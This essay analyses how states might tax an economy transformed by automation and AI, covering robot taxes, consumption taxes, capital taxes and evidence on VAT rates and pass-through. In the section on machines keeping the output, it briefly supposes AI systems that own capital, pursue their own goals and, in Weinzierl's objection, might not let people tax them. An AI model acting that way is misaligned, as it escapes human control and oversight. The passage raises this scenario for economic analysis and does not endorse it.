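Suppose the state removes a small tax on robots, and capital income rises by $150 while wages fall by $50. If the state taxes capital and labour under separate schedules, it can tax away the owners' extra $150 and return $50 to the workers. An hour of work and a dollar of investment then earn the same after tax as before, so nobody has a reason to work or save less. The state has $100 left over to make everyone better off. Jacquet and Lehmann show that this works even if existing taxes are badly designed or firms have market power. Saez's long-run result fits the same condition, because each income in that model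 corresponds to one kind of work.

Scandinavian countries already tax labour and capital income separately. Jacquet and Lehmann point out that this helps when a policy shifts income between workers and owners, but not when it widens the gap between low-skilled and high-skilled wages, because both are taxed on the same schedule. They accept that few countries have a tax system flexible enough to meet their condition in full.

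The case for taxing the two loaves differently depends on who loses from automation. If workers in general lose and owners gain, a higher tax on capital income is the better response, provided the owners cannot easily move their capital abroad. If some workers lose and others gain, a tax on the machine-made loaf may be worth its cost, at least until the losers retire or find a new occupation.

### How high a robot tax should be

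Economists trying to quantify this have mostly studied taxes on robots rather than on the goods robots make. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides American workers into routine and non-routine occupations. It counts as a robot any input that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, which avoids the difficulty of saying what a robot is. People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and keep it for their four-decade careers. Robots become steadily cheaper. The state can use any income tax schedule and vary it by generation, but it cannot observe a person's occupation. The economists chose the model's parameters to match American wages and occupations between 1987 and 2017.

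In the revised version of December 2020, the best tax on robot purchases is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade from 2028, 0.6 percent in the decade from 2038 and zero after that. The tax helps routine workers who chose their occupation long ago and can no longer leave it. But generous treatment of routine workers would draw younger people, who can still choose, into jobs that machines are about to take.

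A government would find this timetable hard to keep. In 2048 there will again be people in routine jobs who cannot switch, and the government will again be tempted to help them with a robot tax. If young people expect this, they have less reason to train for other work. Rebelo and colleagues therefore have to assume that the government can commit to the timetable in advance.

Their reason for the tax also differs from that of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who made the idea famous in 2017 when he proposed taxing robots partly to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In this model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight, in *How a "Robot Tax" Could Reduce Income Inequality* (2017), that he had expected the research to confirm the standard view that such a tax does more harm than good.

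*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) makes fewer assumptions about how firms combine workers and machines. In its formula, the robot tax depends mainly on how much an additional robot widens wage gaps along the pay scale. If robots changed all wages by the same percentage, the best tax would be zero. The tax should be higher when income tax rates are higher, because smaller wage gaps then let the state redistribute the same amount while people work more and pay more income tax.

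Costinot and Werning took the wage effects from a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in American labour markets between 1990 and 2007. In 2007 there was only slightly more than one robot per thousand workers. The best tax on robots is 4.3 percent in Costinot and Werning's main case and between about 3.8 and 6.4 percent in their other cases. An earlier draft, Costinot and Werning (2019), gave a range of 1 to 3.7 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT News article about the published version, also gives the earlier draft's range.

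None of these estimates measures the effect of AI on wages, but a comparison with trade gives a hint of what tax the formula would give for AI. The same method produces a tariff of only 0.07 percent on Chinese imports, although imports changed relative wages about as much as robots did. The tariff is low partly because Americans spent about nine times as much on Chinese imports as on robots, so each dollar of imports did less to widen wage gaps. Spending on AI is also far larger than spending on industrial robots was in 2007, so the tax rate on AI would probably be lower than the rate on robots, unless AI changes relative wages much more than robots did.

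Economists disagree about whether the tax should rise or fall as automation spreads. In a simple example from Costinot and Werning, it falls as machines improve, even though inequality increases, because each additional machine affects wages less than the last. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that the state should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. According to Rebelo and colleagues, an earlier version of Thuemmel's model divided non-routine work into manual and cognitive jobs and let wages vary within each occupation.

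There is more agreement that the tax would achieve little. Thuemmel finds that adjusting the income tax brings most of the available gains, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. Costinot and Werning simulate a government that cannot change a flat income tax of 27 percent. Its best policy ranges from an 11 percent subsidy for machines to a 126 percent tax, depending on how much it cares about inequality. If it can also change the income tax, the best machine tax never exceeds 5.4 percent. Even the extreme rates bring only a small fraction of the benefit of reforming the income tax.

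Shoppers would hardly notice a tax at the rates in these main estimates. If robots account for 40 cents of the price of a $4.00 loaf of bread, a robot tax of 4.3 percent adds less than 2 cents.

### Taxing the robot or the loaf

A tax on robots and a tax on machine-made goods both make machine-made bread more expensive, but they give bakeries different incentives. Under a robot tax, a bakery pays less tax if it uses fewer robots. Under a tax on machine-made bread, it pays the same tax however many people it employs, unless it employs enough that its bread no longer legally counts as machine-made. The tax on bread also applies to the whole price of the loaf, including the part that pays wages. A rate that rose with machines' share of production would be closer to a robot tax but much harder to administer.

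Costinot and Werning give a further reason to prefer taxing producers. The tax is meant to change which workers firms want to hire, so it should change the prices firms face but not the prices households face. In their model, a company that buys a cleaning robot should pay the tax, but a household that buys the same one should not. This seems less convincing when the household would otherwise have hired a cleaner, because its choice then affects cleaners' wages just as a company's would.

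International trade increases the difference between the taxes. Suppose the tax on machine-made goods works like a typical VAT, which applies to imports but not to exports.

| Machine-made bicycle | Tax on robots used at home | Tax on machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| Made and sold at home | Taxed | Taxed |
| Made at home and exported | Taxed | Untaxed |
| Made abroad and imported | Untaxed | Taxed |

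A robot tax raises costs for domestic factories but not for foreign ones. If a domestic bicycle factory loses orders to automated factories abroad, its remaining workers may lose their jobs too, which defeats the purpose of the tax. This risk is probably small if the tax is a few percent and applies only to robots, but it would grow with the rate and with robots' share of costs.

A tax on machine-made bicycles treats domestic and foreign factories alike in the home market, but it does less for the workers it is meant to help. Exporters have no new reason to employ people, because their bicycles leave the country untaxed. Shoppers avoiding the tax may buy handmade bicycles from abroad, which raises wages there instead. The state would also need to know how foreign factories make their bicycles, and trade law may restrict taxes that depend on production methods.

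### Whether tax law already favours machines

Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) argue in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* that American tax law favors machines over workers, whereas the comparison so far has started from a tax system that treats the two alike. A firm that replaces an employee with a machine no longer owes payroll tax on that person's wages. It can also deduct the machine's cost faster than the machine wears out, which postpones part of its tax bill.

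Suppose an employee earns $50,000 a year and the employer pays 7.65 percent of that in payroll tax, or $3,825. A machine that does the same work for $52,000 a year is cheaper for the firm, although it costs $2,000 more than the employee before tax. All employers pay the same tax on wages, so if the employee finds another job that pays as much, production may still be efficient in Diamond and Mirrlees's sense. Resources are wasted when people who were willing to work for $50,000 work less or stop altogether. Faster tax deductions for machines are harder to defend, because they favour some business inputs over others.

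Abbott and Bogenschneider put the tax on workers' earnings at 25 to 55 percent, counting every kind of tax. Rebelo and colleagues report that Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated the effective tax on income from equipment and software at about 10 percent before the 2017 tax reform and 5 percent afterwards. The two sets of figures were calculated with different methods, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much the tax system favors machines over workers.

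Abbott and Bogenschneider also warn that automation could cost governments hundreds of billions of dollars or more a year. They reach this figure by multiplying the wages that automation could eliminate by the tax rate on workers. This method overstates the loss, because many displaced workers would find other jobs and the firms that replaced them would pay tax on any extra profits.

Their proposals include an automation tax modelled on unemployment insurance, tax breaks for employing people, a higher corporate tax rate and an end to deductions for machines that replace workers. Some would do much more than restore neutrality. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a firm that could not deduct a $100,000 robot would pay an extra $21,000 in tax. That is 21 percent of the robot's price, more than three times the highest rate in Costinot and Werning's estimates for robots.

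If the tax system favours machines, changing the rules that favour them is a more precise remedy than a special tax on machine-made goods. The state can cut payroll taxes, or slow down deductions for all equipment, which requires no definition of a robot. A tax on the goods would apply to imports whose makers never received the American deduction and exempt exports whose makers did.

Correcting the bias could also achieve much of what the robot-tax models recommend. Rebelo and colleagues calculate that the 10 percent tax on equipment income was equivalent to a 3.8 percent tax on buying robots, and that the reform reduced this to 1.8 percent. They recommend 5.1 percent for the present decade, and returning to the old rate would close about 60 percent of the gap. South Korea announced a change of this kind in 2017. It only reduced an existing tax break, worth 3 to 7 percent of a company's investment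 in automation equipment, by up to two percentage points, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

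## Taxing consumption when wages are a small share of income

Economists who favour a robot tax mostly want it to protect wages, but protecting wages matters less if they become a small part of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how a state should raise money in that case. In the first of their two stages, machines do nearly all the work, but people still consume what the machines make. In the second, AI systems consume much of the output. For the first stage, they recommend relying on consumption taxes and expect taxing goods at different rates to become more useful, though for reasons that have little to do with luxuries.

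People in the model differ in how much they can earn per hour and how much wealth they start with. Capital receives a fixed share of income, *α*, and workers receive the rest. The state can tax wages, consumption, capital income and existing wealth, each at a single constant rate, and it pays everyone an equal dividend. The model has only one consumption good, so it doesn't distinguish luxuries from necessities.

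### A consumption tax as a tax on wages and wealth

A constant consumption tax has the same effects as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on the wealth people already own. If *τ* is the consumption tax as a share of the pre-tax price, the other two taxes both have the rate

*τ* / (1 + *τ*).

Suppose *τ* is 25 percent, which makes the equivalent rate 20 percent. Someone has $100,000 in savings and will earn $400,000 in wages over a lifetime, leaving aside interest and the dividend. Under the consumption tax, the $500,000 buys goods worth $400,000 before tax. Under the wealth and wage taxes, the person keeps $80,000 of the savings and $320,000 of the wages, which also buy goods worth $400,000. The state receives the wealth tax sooner, so it has to save part of it to match the later revenue from the consumption tax.

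The consumption tax does not discourage saving. Suppose an investment doubles in 15 years. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $1,250 buys $1,000 of goods today or $2,000 of goods in 15 years, so waiting still doubles what the saver can buy. A 20 percent tax on investment income would leave only $2,250 after 15 years, so waiting would multiply what the saver can buy by 1.8.

For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood show that replacing a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax makes everyone in the model better off. They assume that differences in earning power never change and that anyone can borrow. Without those assumptions, some people could lose from the switch. An unexpected rise in the consumption tax also takes part of what people have already saved, which retired people may find unfair.

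### How much a wage tax can raise

In the model, people work less when the state taxes wages more. Let *ε*, the labour supply elasticity, be the percentage by which they work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent. A higher rate brings in more per dollar of wages but shrinks output, and revenue peaks when the rate is 1 / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)). Workers receive 1 − *α* of output, so the most that the state can collect, as a share of output, is

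(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, this gives the following figures.

| Capital's share of output | Wages' share of output | Wage tax rate that raises most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 80% | 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 98% | 5% |

Total tax revenue in the United States is about 25 percent of GDP. With these numbers, a wage tax alone could not raise that much once capital's share of income passed about 71 percent.

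No government would want to go near the ceiling. At the 75 percent rate in the first row, people would work half as much as without the tax, and output would be 37 percent lower even if the stock of machines stayed the same. The 49 percent would then equal only 31 percent of what the economy could have produced.

The ceiling on revenue from taxing wages is a share of output, not a fixed sum. If output grew fivefold while wages fell from 65 to 20 percent of it, total wages would still rise by about half, and the state could collect more from them than before. But this revenue would grow more slowly than capital owners' incomes, so a state concerned about relative inequality would look for another source. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

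### Near-equality with one rate

In the limiting case, nobody works for pay, output is proportional to capital, and people differ only in how much capital they own. Suppose that, after saving, person A has $10,000 a year to spend and person B has $190,000. The state taxes all consumption at one rate and divides the revenue equally between them.

| Tax as a share of the pre-tax price | A consumes | B consumes |
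|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| 100% | $55,000 | $145,000 |
| 400% | $82,000 | $118,000 |
| 1,900% | $95,500 | $104,500 |

At a tax rate of 400 percent of the pre-tax price, 80 percent of what a buyer pays is tax. As the rate rises without limit, consumption approaches full equality. In the model this creates no inefficiency, because there is no work to discourage and the tax rate is the same whether people spend now or later.

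The state achieves this without a list of luxuries, even if B buys yachts and A buys bread.

### Why differentiated rates could matter more

Korinek and Lockwood note that, in practice, very high consumption taxes would lead people to evade the tax, buy goods it does not cover, or do unpaid work at home instead of buying something. The paper does not formally model these responses or estimate their size, but it draws on earlier research to explain how different rates could limit the damage.

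Their example of unpaid work is washing dishes. Suppose a dishwasher uses $1.00 of machinery, detergent and electricity per load. Washing by hand uses 10 cents of soap and hot water, plus time that the person values at $1.20. With a 20 percent tax on all goods, the dishwasher costs $1.20 and washing by hand costs $1.32 including time, so the person uses the machine. With a 50 percent tax, the machine costs $1.50 and washing by hand costs $1.35. The person now washes by hand, even though it costs 30 cents more per load before tax, and the state collects 5 cents instead of 50.

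The usual remedy, similar to Corlett and Hague's rule for leisure goods, is to tax goods used in time-consuming activities at a higher rate. Here the tax on soap and hot water would have to exceed 200 percent, because they make up so little of the cost of washing dishes by hand. Taxing the dishwasher at less than 35 percent would also work and seems more practical.

A higher rate also gives people more reason to evade the tax. A builder who charges $1,000 for a repair can offer to take cash and leave out the tax, which saves the customer $100 at a 10 percent rate and $500 at a 50 percent rate. The state can set a lower rate on work that is easy to hide and a higher one on sales it can monitor, such as digital services, an example Korinek and Lockwood give. It can also tax goods that go with the hidden work, such as tiles and paint. Under a VAT, a builder who reports the job gets credit for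 the tax on tiles, so a higher rate on tiles would increase the total tax only on cash jobs and on repairs that people do themselves.

These problems already exist, but most economists consider them too small to justify the complexity of many rates, because governments keep taxes fairly low to avoid discouraging work. If work mattered less, a state might choose much higher rates. Losses from evasion and unpaid work grow roughly with the square of the rate, so they would then become the main limits on taxation. Differentiated rates can reduce those losses, whereas under the conditions of the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem they don't reduce the harm to work. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect Ramsey's approach, which sets rates according to how buyers respond, to become relevant again in rich countries.

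Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is not convinced that the gains from differentiated rates would be worth the complexity. If AI makes everyone much richer, low rates may be enough to pay for the state and for redistribution. For example, a dividend of $20,000 requires a 25 percent tax when the average person consumes goods worth $80,000, but only 5 percent when the average is $400,000. But if voters want the dividend to keep pace with average consumption, the rate stays at 25 percent no matter how rich the country becomes. Differentiated rates are therefore more likely to matter if people care about relative inequality than if they want everyone to reach a fixed standard of living.

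It is also hard to predict how people without jobs would spend their time. They might do more housework because they have more hours free. But if they value their time much less than workers do, some would wash dishes by hand even without a tax, so the tax would cause no waste in their case.

### What the case for taxing luxuries still needs

None of these reasons depends on whether the buyers are rich. Commentators nevertheless suggest luxury taxes for an automated economy. In Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen proposes higher consumption taxes on things that wealthy people buy disproportionately, such as paintings and yachts. To reach that conclusion from Korinek and Lockwood's analysis, one would have to add at least one premise:

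- **The state cannot raise the uniform rate or the dividend far enough.** A luxury tax could then do some of the redistribution. But Korinek and Lockwood's own answer to a capped consumption tax is a tax on income from capital, so a luxury tax would also have to work better than that.
- **Luxuries are harder to hide or replace than necessities.** This is true of some luxuries but not in general. A rich buyer can keep a yacht in another country, while few people go abroad for bread.
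- **The prices of luxuries contain more rent.** This is true of a beach house, but a tax on the land alone would be more precise, because it would not discourage anyone from building the house.
- **Luxury spending harms other people.** This is Robert Frank's argument about status, and it applies whether or not people work.

The premise about rent fits an automated economy best. In an extension of the model, Korinek and Lockwood add an asset that nobody can produce more of, such as land, radio spectrum or orbital slots for satellites. The income from it is rent, and taxing rent becomes more valuable as more income goes to owners. Many such assets are unrelated to luxuries, though. Everyone uses spectrum to make phone calls, for example.

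### Which AI taxes fall on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood sort the taxes that politicians propose for AI into taxes on final use and taxes on capital. They see taxes on final use as suited to the first stage and would mostly save taxes on capital for the second.

| Proposal | What it taxes | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Computing hardware, which is capital | Mainly the second stage |
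| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots, which are capital | Mainly the second stage |
| Token tax | Consumption, if only final users pay it | First stage |
| Tax on robot services | Consumption, such as home cleaning by a robot | First stage |
| Tax on digital services | Consumption, such as an AI subscription | First stage |

A robot is capital when a factory buys it but consumption when a household buys it to clean the kitchen, so the state should tax only the household's purchase. In the first stage, taxes on compute and robots can supplement consumption taxes if those do not raise enough. Korinek and Stiglitz have also argued that taxing machines that replace workers could steer inventors towards machines that help workers. This reason for taxing them no longer applies once human work has lost most of its value.

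Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that a token tax which exempts businesses is a sales tax or VAT on AI services. If a country's VAT already covers AI subscriptions, adding a token tax taxes them at a higher rate than other goods. The extra rate needs a justification, such as ease of collection. Albrecht also quotes Korinek saying that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

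The advice not to tax computing hardware suits AI companies. Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, though he and Lockwood state in their article that Anthropic had no input into the work. The advice also follows from Diamond and Mirrlees's much older argument against taxing business inputs.

### When machines keep the output

A consumption tax raises nothing from data-centre earnings that are reinvested in another data centre. In the second stage, AI systems own the capital, spend part of the output on their own purposes and reinvest the rest. This could happen because the systems pursue goals of their own, or because a few owners already have all they want and keep reinvesting. Taxing luxuries would not help, since hardly anyone spends the money on them.

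Korinek and Lockwood compare the state's problem to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose $100 of AI capital grows to $120 in a year, after whatever the AI spends on itself. The state takes a percentage of the $120 for people to consume and leaves the rest to grow. If it takes 4 percent, people receive $4.80 this year, and their consumption then grows by about 15 percent a year. If it takes 10 percent, they receive $12 this year, but their consumption grows by only 8 percent a year and after about 15 years is lower than it would have been at the 4 percent rate.

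In the simplest version, the best tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 percent a year. It does not depend on how productive the AI is. Under a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate in this example is about 11 percent. Either rate applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit, so the tax is closer to an annual wealth tax than to an ordinary income tax.

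Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much in this stage if people no longer controlled the AI, since it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it. If people were still in charge, abundance would make the lost investment a minor concern. The first objection is hard to answer because the model assumes that the state can collect any tax it chooses. The formula is more useful when human owners reinvest nearly everything and the state can still tax them.

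### Taxing capital instead of consumption

Some economists would tax capital well before that stage. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once machines can replace workers completely, a high and progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to limit inequality. In a note added in January 2026, the essay concedes that a flat consumption tax paid out as equal dividends would cause no inefficiency in the simple economy where output is proportional to capital, but it still gives two reasons to tax capital.

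A consumption tax is neutral between spending now and saving only if people trust the state to keep the rate the same. If rich people expect a future government to cut the rate, they can postpone their spending until then.

The other is about power. In the earlier example, a very high consumption tax brings A and B close to equal consumption, but B still owns 95 percent of the machines if both spend the same fraction of their capital. B could use that ownership to influence politics and perhaps abolish the tax. Trammell and Patel want ownership to be widespread and would especially tax large inheritances. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, so taxing inheritances probably discourages saving less.

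A capital tax discourages saving, which would do more harm in an economy of this kind than it does today. Today, lower saving eventually makes the economy smaller but does not permanently slow its growth. If output is proportional to capital, it reduces growth for as long as the tax lasts. A tax that cut growth from 5 to 4 percent a year would leave output 38 percent lower after 50 years. Owners could also avoid the tax by investing abroad, so Trammell and Patel think it would need strong international coordination. A consumption tax is harder to avoid this way because it depends on where people live and shop, and people move less readily than investments.

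Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as they earn wages. Suppose savers insist on a return of 5 percent after tax. With a 20 percent tax on returns, an investment must earn 6.25 percent before tax, so firms drop every project that would have earned between 5 and 6.25 percent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. International coordination does not prevent this, because savers can still consume more instead of investing.

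Albrecht also regards an economy with no wages as an extreme case. If machines and workers are not perfect substitutes, wages become negligible only if capital keeps growing without limit. For that to happen, the return on new machines must always exceed the return savers require plus the machines' annual loss of value. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers require 3 percent, each new machine must return more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist.

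Weinzierl defends capital taxes on different grounds, arguing that taxes also help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this could be worth more than the lost investment if the owners of AI become extremely rich. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, although standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl's argument rests on a political judgement that an economic model cannot settle, but it helps explain why voters might reject a system that taxed only spending.

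The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Trammell told Patel in a later conversation that how a state raises revenue and what it hands out are separate choices. A state could tax consumption, buy shares with the money and give them to everyone, which would spread ownership without taxing investment. Korinek and Lockwood also support broad ownership of AI companies. Combining a consumption tax with broad ownership would address much of the worry about power, provided that people kept their shares instead of selling them to the rich.

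Weinzierl would spend the money on subsidies for work instead of equal dividends. The subsidies could support work that gives people a sense of purpose but that the market does not reward. Korinek found in earlier research that paying only people who work makes sense if work has benefits they overlook, such as social ties or political stability, but that otherwise it is better to let people choose whether to work. A work subsidy would weaken the case for taxing everything at one rate, because a uniform tax relies on the dividend to protect people who earn nothing.

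### Strengthening existing taxes first

Wages still make up most of income, and some tax experts see no need for a special tax on AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center commentary, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel would first strengthen existing taxes on income from capital. For example, Congress could raise corporate and capital gains tax rates, or end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains that built up before they inherited. Gordon and Patel also mention a broad consumption tax, which would tax income from capital when people spend it.

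*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) projects US federal debt under four AI scenarios. Without an AI boom, official projections put debt at 175 percent of GDP in 2056, up from 101 percent today. AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points in the four scenarios, which still leaves debt higher than it is now. Debt rises least when AI displaces many workers and capital receives all the gains. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income tax rates, debt would fall below its present share of GDP.

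*How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, the economists' summary in World Commerce Review, reports that growth is fastest in the scenario where capital gains most. The comparison therefore shows only that fast growth can outweigh the harm from lower taxes on capital. It doesn't show that a shift from wages to capital itself helps the budget, so it doesn't refute the worry that such a shift would leave the state short of revenue.

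The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal rates on both labour and capital at about 40 percent, and so concludes that there is no bias towards capital to correct. It supports taxing large AI fortunes when their owners spend them, which agrees with Korinek and Lockwood on this question, but it also calls for cuts to government spending.

American companies can often deduct the cost of equipment quickly and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. Together, these deductions can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Congress could end that subsidy, which would strengthen the taxation of capital without taxing its normal return. This change would fit both the Tax Policy Center's approach and Korinek and Lockwood's.

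## What reduced rates and luxury taxes have done

Most of the arguments so far rest on models, but governments have taxed necessities lightly for decades, and several have tried taxing luxuries heavily. *VAT Rate Structures in Theory and Practice* (Thomas, 2024) reports that of the 37 countries with a VAT in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 31 charge a reduced rate on at least basic foods. Food is by far the most important case because it takes up 18.5 percent of household spending on average, compared with about 1 percent for books and newspapers together.

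### Who gains from low rates on necessities

A 2014 OECD study of 20 countries used household data to simulate removing each reduced rate. The extra tax a household would then pay is the amount the reduced rate saves it now. The findings are easier to follow with an invented example of two households, in which the state cuts a 10 percent VAT to zero and shops pass on the whole cut.

| | Spends $20,000 a year | Spends $100,000 a year |
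|---|---|---|
| Food, before tax | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Saving on food | $500 (2.5% of spending) | $1,200 (1.2%) |
| Restaurant meals, before tax | $600 | $8,000 |
| Saving on restaurant meals | $60 (0.3%) | $800 (0.8%) |

Low rates on food, water and energy were mostly progressive, but rich households gained at least as much money from them as poor ones, and sometimes far more. Low rates on restaurant meals, hotels and books were often regressive.

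Thomas (2020), in *Reassessing the regressivity of the VAT*, studied VAT as a whole in 27 countries. VAT was regressive in all of them when measured against a year's income. As a share of spending, it was roughly proportional or slightly progressive in 23, and very slightly regressive in Chile, Hungary, Latvia and New Zealand. Saving accounts for the difference. Thomas prefers the spending measure because people pay VAT on their savings when they spend them, although this measure hides the advantage of people who never spend their fortunes.

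Chile and New Zealand tax almost everything at one rate, so the comparison suggests that reduced rates make VAT a little more progressive. Even with reduced rates, VAT raised the share of people below a poverty line of half of median spending from 8.1 to 11.1 percent on average, before counting anything that the revenue paid for.

### Where poor households shop outside the tax

In poorer countries, many households buy their food from market stalls or grow it themselves. A zero rate on food does little for people whose food already carries no tax. Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen (2022) measured how much this matters in *Informality, Consumption Taxes and Redistribution*, using surveys of about 400,000 households in 32 low- and middle-income countries that recorded where people bought each item. They assumed that supermarkets and specialised shops charge VAT, while stalls and corner shops do not.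 This is a simplification, but it is supported by Mexico's retail census, where only 9.5 percent of small traditional stores reported paying VAT.

In every country studied, richer households spent a smaller share of their money at untaxed sellers. In Rwanda, that share fell from 90 percent in the poorest tenth of households to 70 percent in the richest tenth. In Mexico, it fell from 55 to 25 percent. Even a VAT with a single rate is therefore progressive in these countries.

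| Average of the 32 countries | Tax rate of the richest fifth, relative to the poorest fifth |
|---|---|
| One rate, stalls untaxed | 2.0 times |
| Food exempt, stalls untaxed | 2.2 times |
| One rate, every sale taxed | 1.0 times |
| Food exempt, every sale taxed | 1.6 times |

Exempting food therefore reduces inequality less than it would if every seller paid the tax. In the poorest countries it did not reduce inequality, because richer households spent a slightly larger share of their budgets on food from taxed shops than poorer households did. In the upper-middle-income countries, where most people use supermarkets, it reduced inequality moderately.

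Untaxed sellers might raise their prices when VAT rises, because their supplies cost more or their competitors charge more. In January 2014 Mexico raised VAT from 11 to 16 percent near its borders and left it at 16 percent elsewhere. Bachas and colleagues compared prices in the two areas and found that modern stores passed on 75 percent of the increase. Traditional stores passed on about 16 percent, which is statistically hard to tell from zero. If those figures held in all 32 countries, the richest tenth would still face a tax rate 70 percent higher than the poorest tenth.

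A tax on automated output might spare poor households in such countries for the same reason, and because much of what they grow or cook at home involves few machines. But stalls also sell factory-made biscuits and soap, and a tax collected at the factory would apply to those.

### How much of a tax cut reaches the buyer

The OECD assumes in its estimates that shops pass on the full saving from a reduced rate to customers. Studies of actual tax cuts show that the share passed on varies widely. The third column of the table shows how much prices would have fallen if shops had passed on the entire cut.

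| Tax cut | VAT rate | Full pass-through | What prices did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hairdressers, 2000 | 17.5% to 6% | −9.8% | Fell by close to the full amount |
| French sit-down restaurants, 2009 | 19.6% to 5.5% | −11.8% | −1.9% after 30 months |
| Finnish restaurants, 2010 | 22% to 13% | −7.4% | −2% |
| Swedish food, 2026 | 12% to 6% | −5.4% | −5.5% in the first month |

The best-documented case is France's July 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants. Many restaurant owners had promised to share the gain equally with customers and staff, but the promise was not binding (Benzarti and Carloni 2018, *Who benefited from the July 2009 sit-down restaurant value-added tax cuts?*). Benzarti and Carloni's *Who Really Benefits from Consumption Tax Cuts?* compared restaurants' accounts with those of other service firms before and after the cut. Owners kept about 56 percent of the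 gain, while employees received 19 percent, customers 14 percent and suppliers 12 percent. The cut cost the state about €3 billion in 2010 and created few jobs.

Benzarti and Carloni had only a national price index for restaurant meals, so they could not track prices on individual menus. Costs also rose at the time for other reasons, including the end of a payroll subsidy, so they think owners may have kept even more than estimated.

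Finland lowered VAT on hairdressing from 22 to 8 percent in January 2007, as part of a European experiment, and raised it by the same 14 points, from 9 to 23 percent, in January 2012. In *What Goes Up May Not Come Down*, Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues (2017) compared hairdressers with beauty salons, which paid the ordinary rate throughout, and found that prices responded twice as strongly to the rise as to the cut. About 60 percent of hairdressers kept their prices the same after the cut. After the rise, only a quarter did, and about half passed on the full increase.

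Suppose a haircut costs €30, and hairdressers pass on a third of such a VAT cut and two thirds of the rise that reverses it. The price falls to about €28.90, then climbs to about €31.30, even though the tax has returned to its original rate. In Finland, profits and markups also stayed above their old level for years after the cut ended. *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* found a similar asymmetry across the European Union between 1996 and 2015. *VAT cuts do not increase consumer purchasing power*, a later summary from the Finnish research institute VATT, reports a larger gap, with rises moving prices three to four times as much as cuts.

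The simple formula for pass-through gives the same answer for tax rises and tax cuts, so it cannot explain why rises are passed on more fully. This asymmetry is a problem for a state that wants to fund a tax cut on bread with a higher tax on yachts, because yacht buyers may pay most of the rise while bread buyers receive only part of the cut.

Bernardino, Brinca and colleagues (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Supply Shocks in Necessity Goods*, matched monthly prices across Europe with every VAT change between 2000 and 2019 and found that only about 24 percent of a change had reached prices after four months. Another study, which Thomas reviews, found that prices reflected almost all of a change in the standard rate but only about 30 percent of a change in reduced rates. One likely reason is that a change in the standard rate affects nearly every seller at once.

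Food in supermarkets seems to be an exception. Norway's low rate on food reached prices in full, according to Thomas's review, and so did Sweden's halving of VAT on food, which runs from 1 April 2026 to the end of 2027. *Analys av livsmedelsprisernas utveckling augusti 2025 till januari 2026*, by the government's economic forecasting institute, Konjunkturinstitutet, had calculated that full pass-through would lower prices by 5.4 percent. Finansdepartementet's *Matpriskommissionen delredovisning 2* (2026) reports that they fell by 5.5 percent between March and April, and that every grocery chain took part. Restaurant chains also pay the lower rate on takeaway meals, but hardly lowered their prices.

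Supermarkets compete on the price of goods that shoppers can easily compare, and in Sweden an official commission was monitoring them. Suppliers may also have funded part of the fall in prices. Livsmedelsföretagen (2026), the trade body of Swedish food producers, complains that retailers use the tax cut to justify refusing price increases while producers' costs are rising. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the fall in prices overstates what the tax cut alone achieved. The Finnish evidence suggests that the more important test will come when the cut ends.

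### Luxury taxes in the United States and Canada

In 1990 the US Congress passed a tax on expensive cars, boats, aircraft, jewellery and furs, starting in January 1991. Canada introduced a similar tax in September 2022. Both applied only above a price threshold.

| | United States, 1991 | Canada, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | above $30,000 | above C$100,000 |
| Boats | above $100,000 | above C$250,000 |
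| Aircraft | above $250,000 | above C$100,000 |
| Jewellery and furs | above $10,000 | no tax |
| Rate | 10% of the part above the threshold | 20% of the part above the threshold, or 10% of the whole price if that is less |

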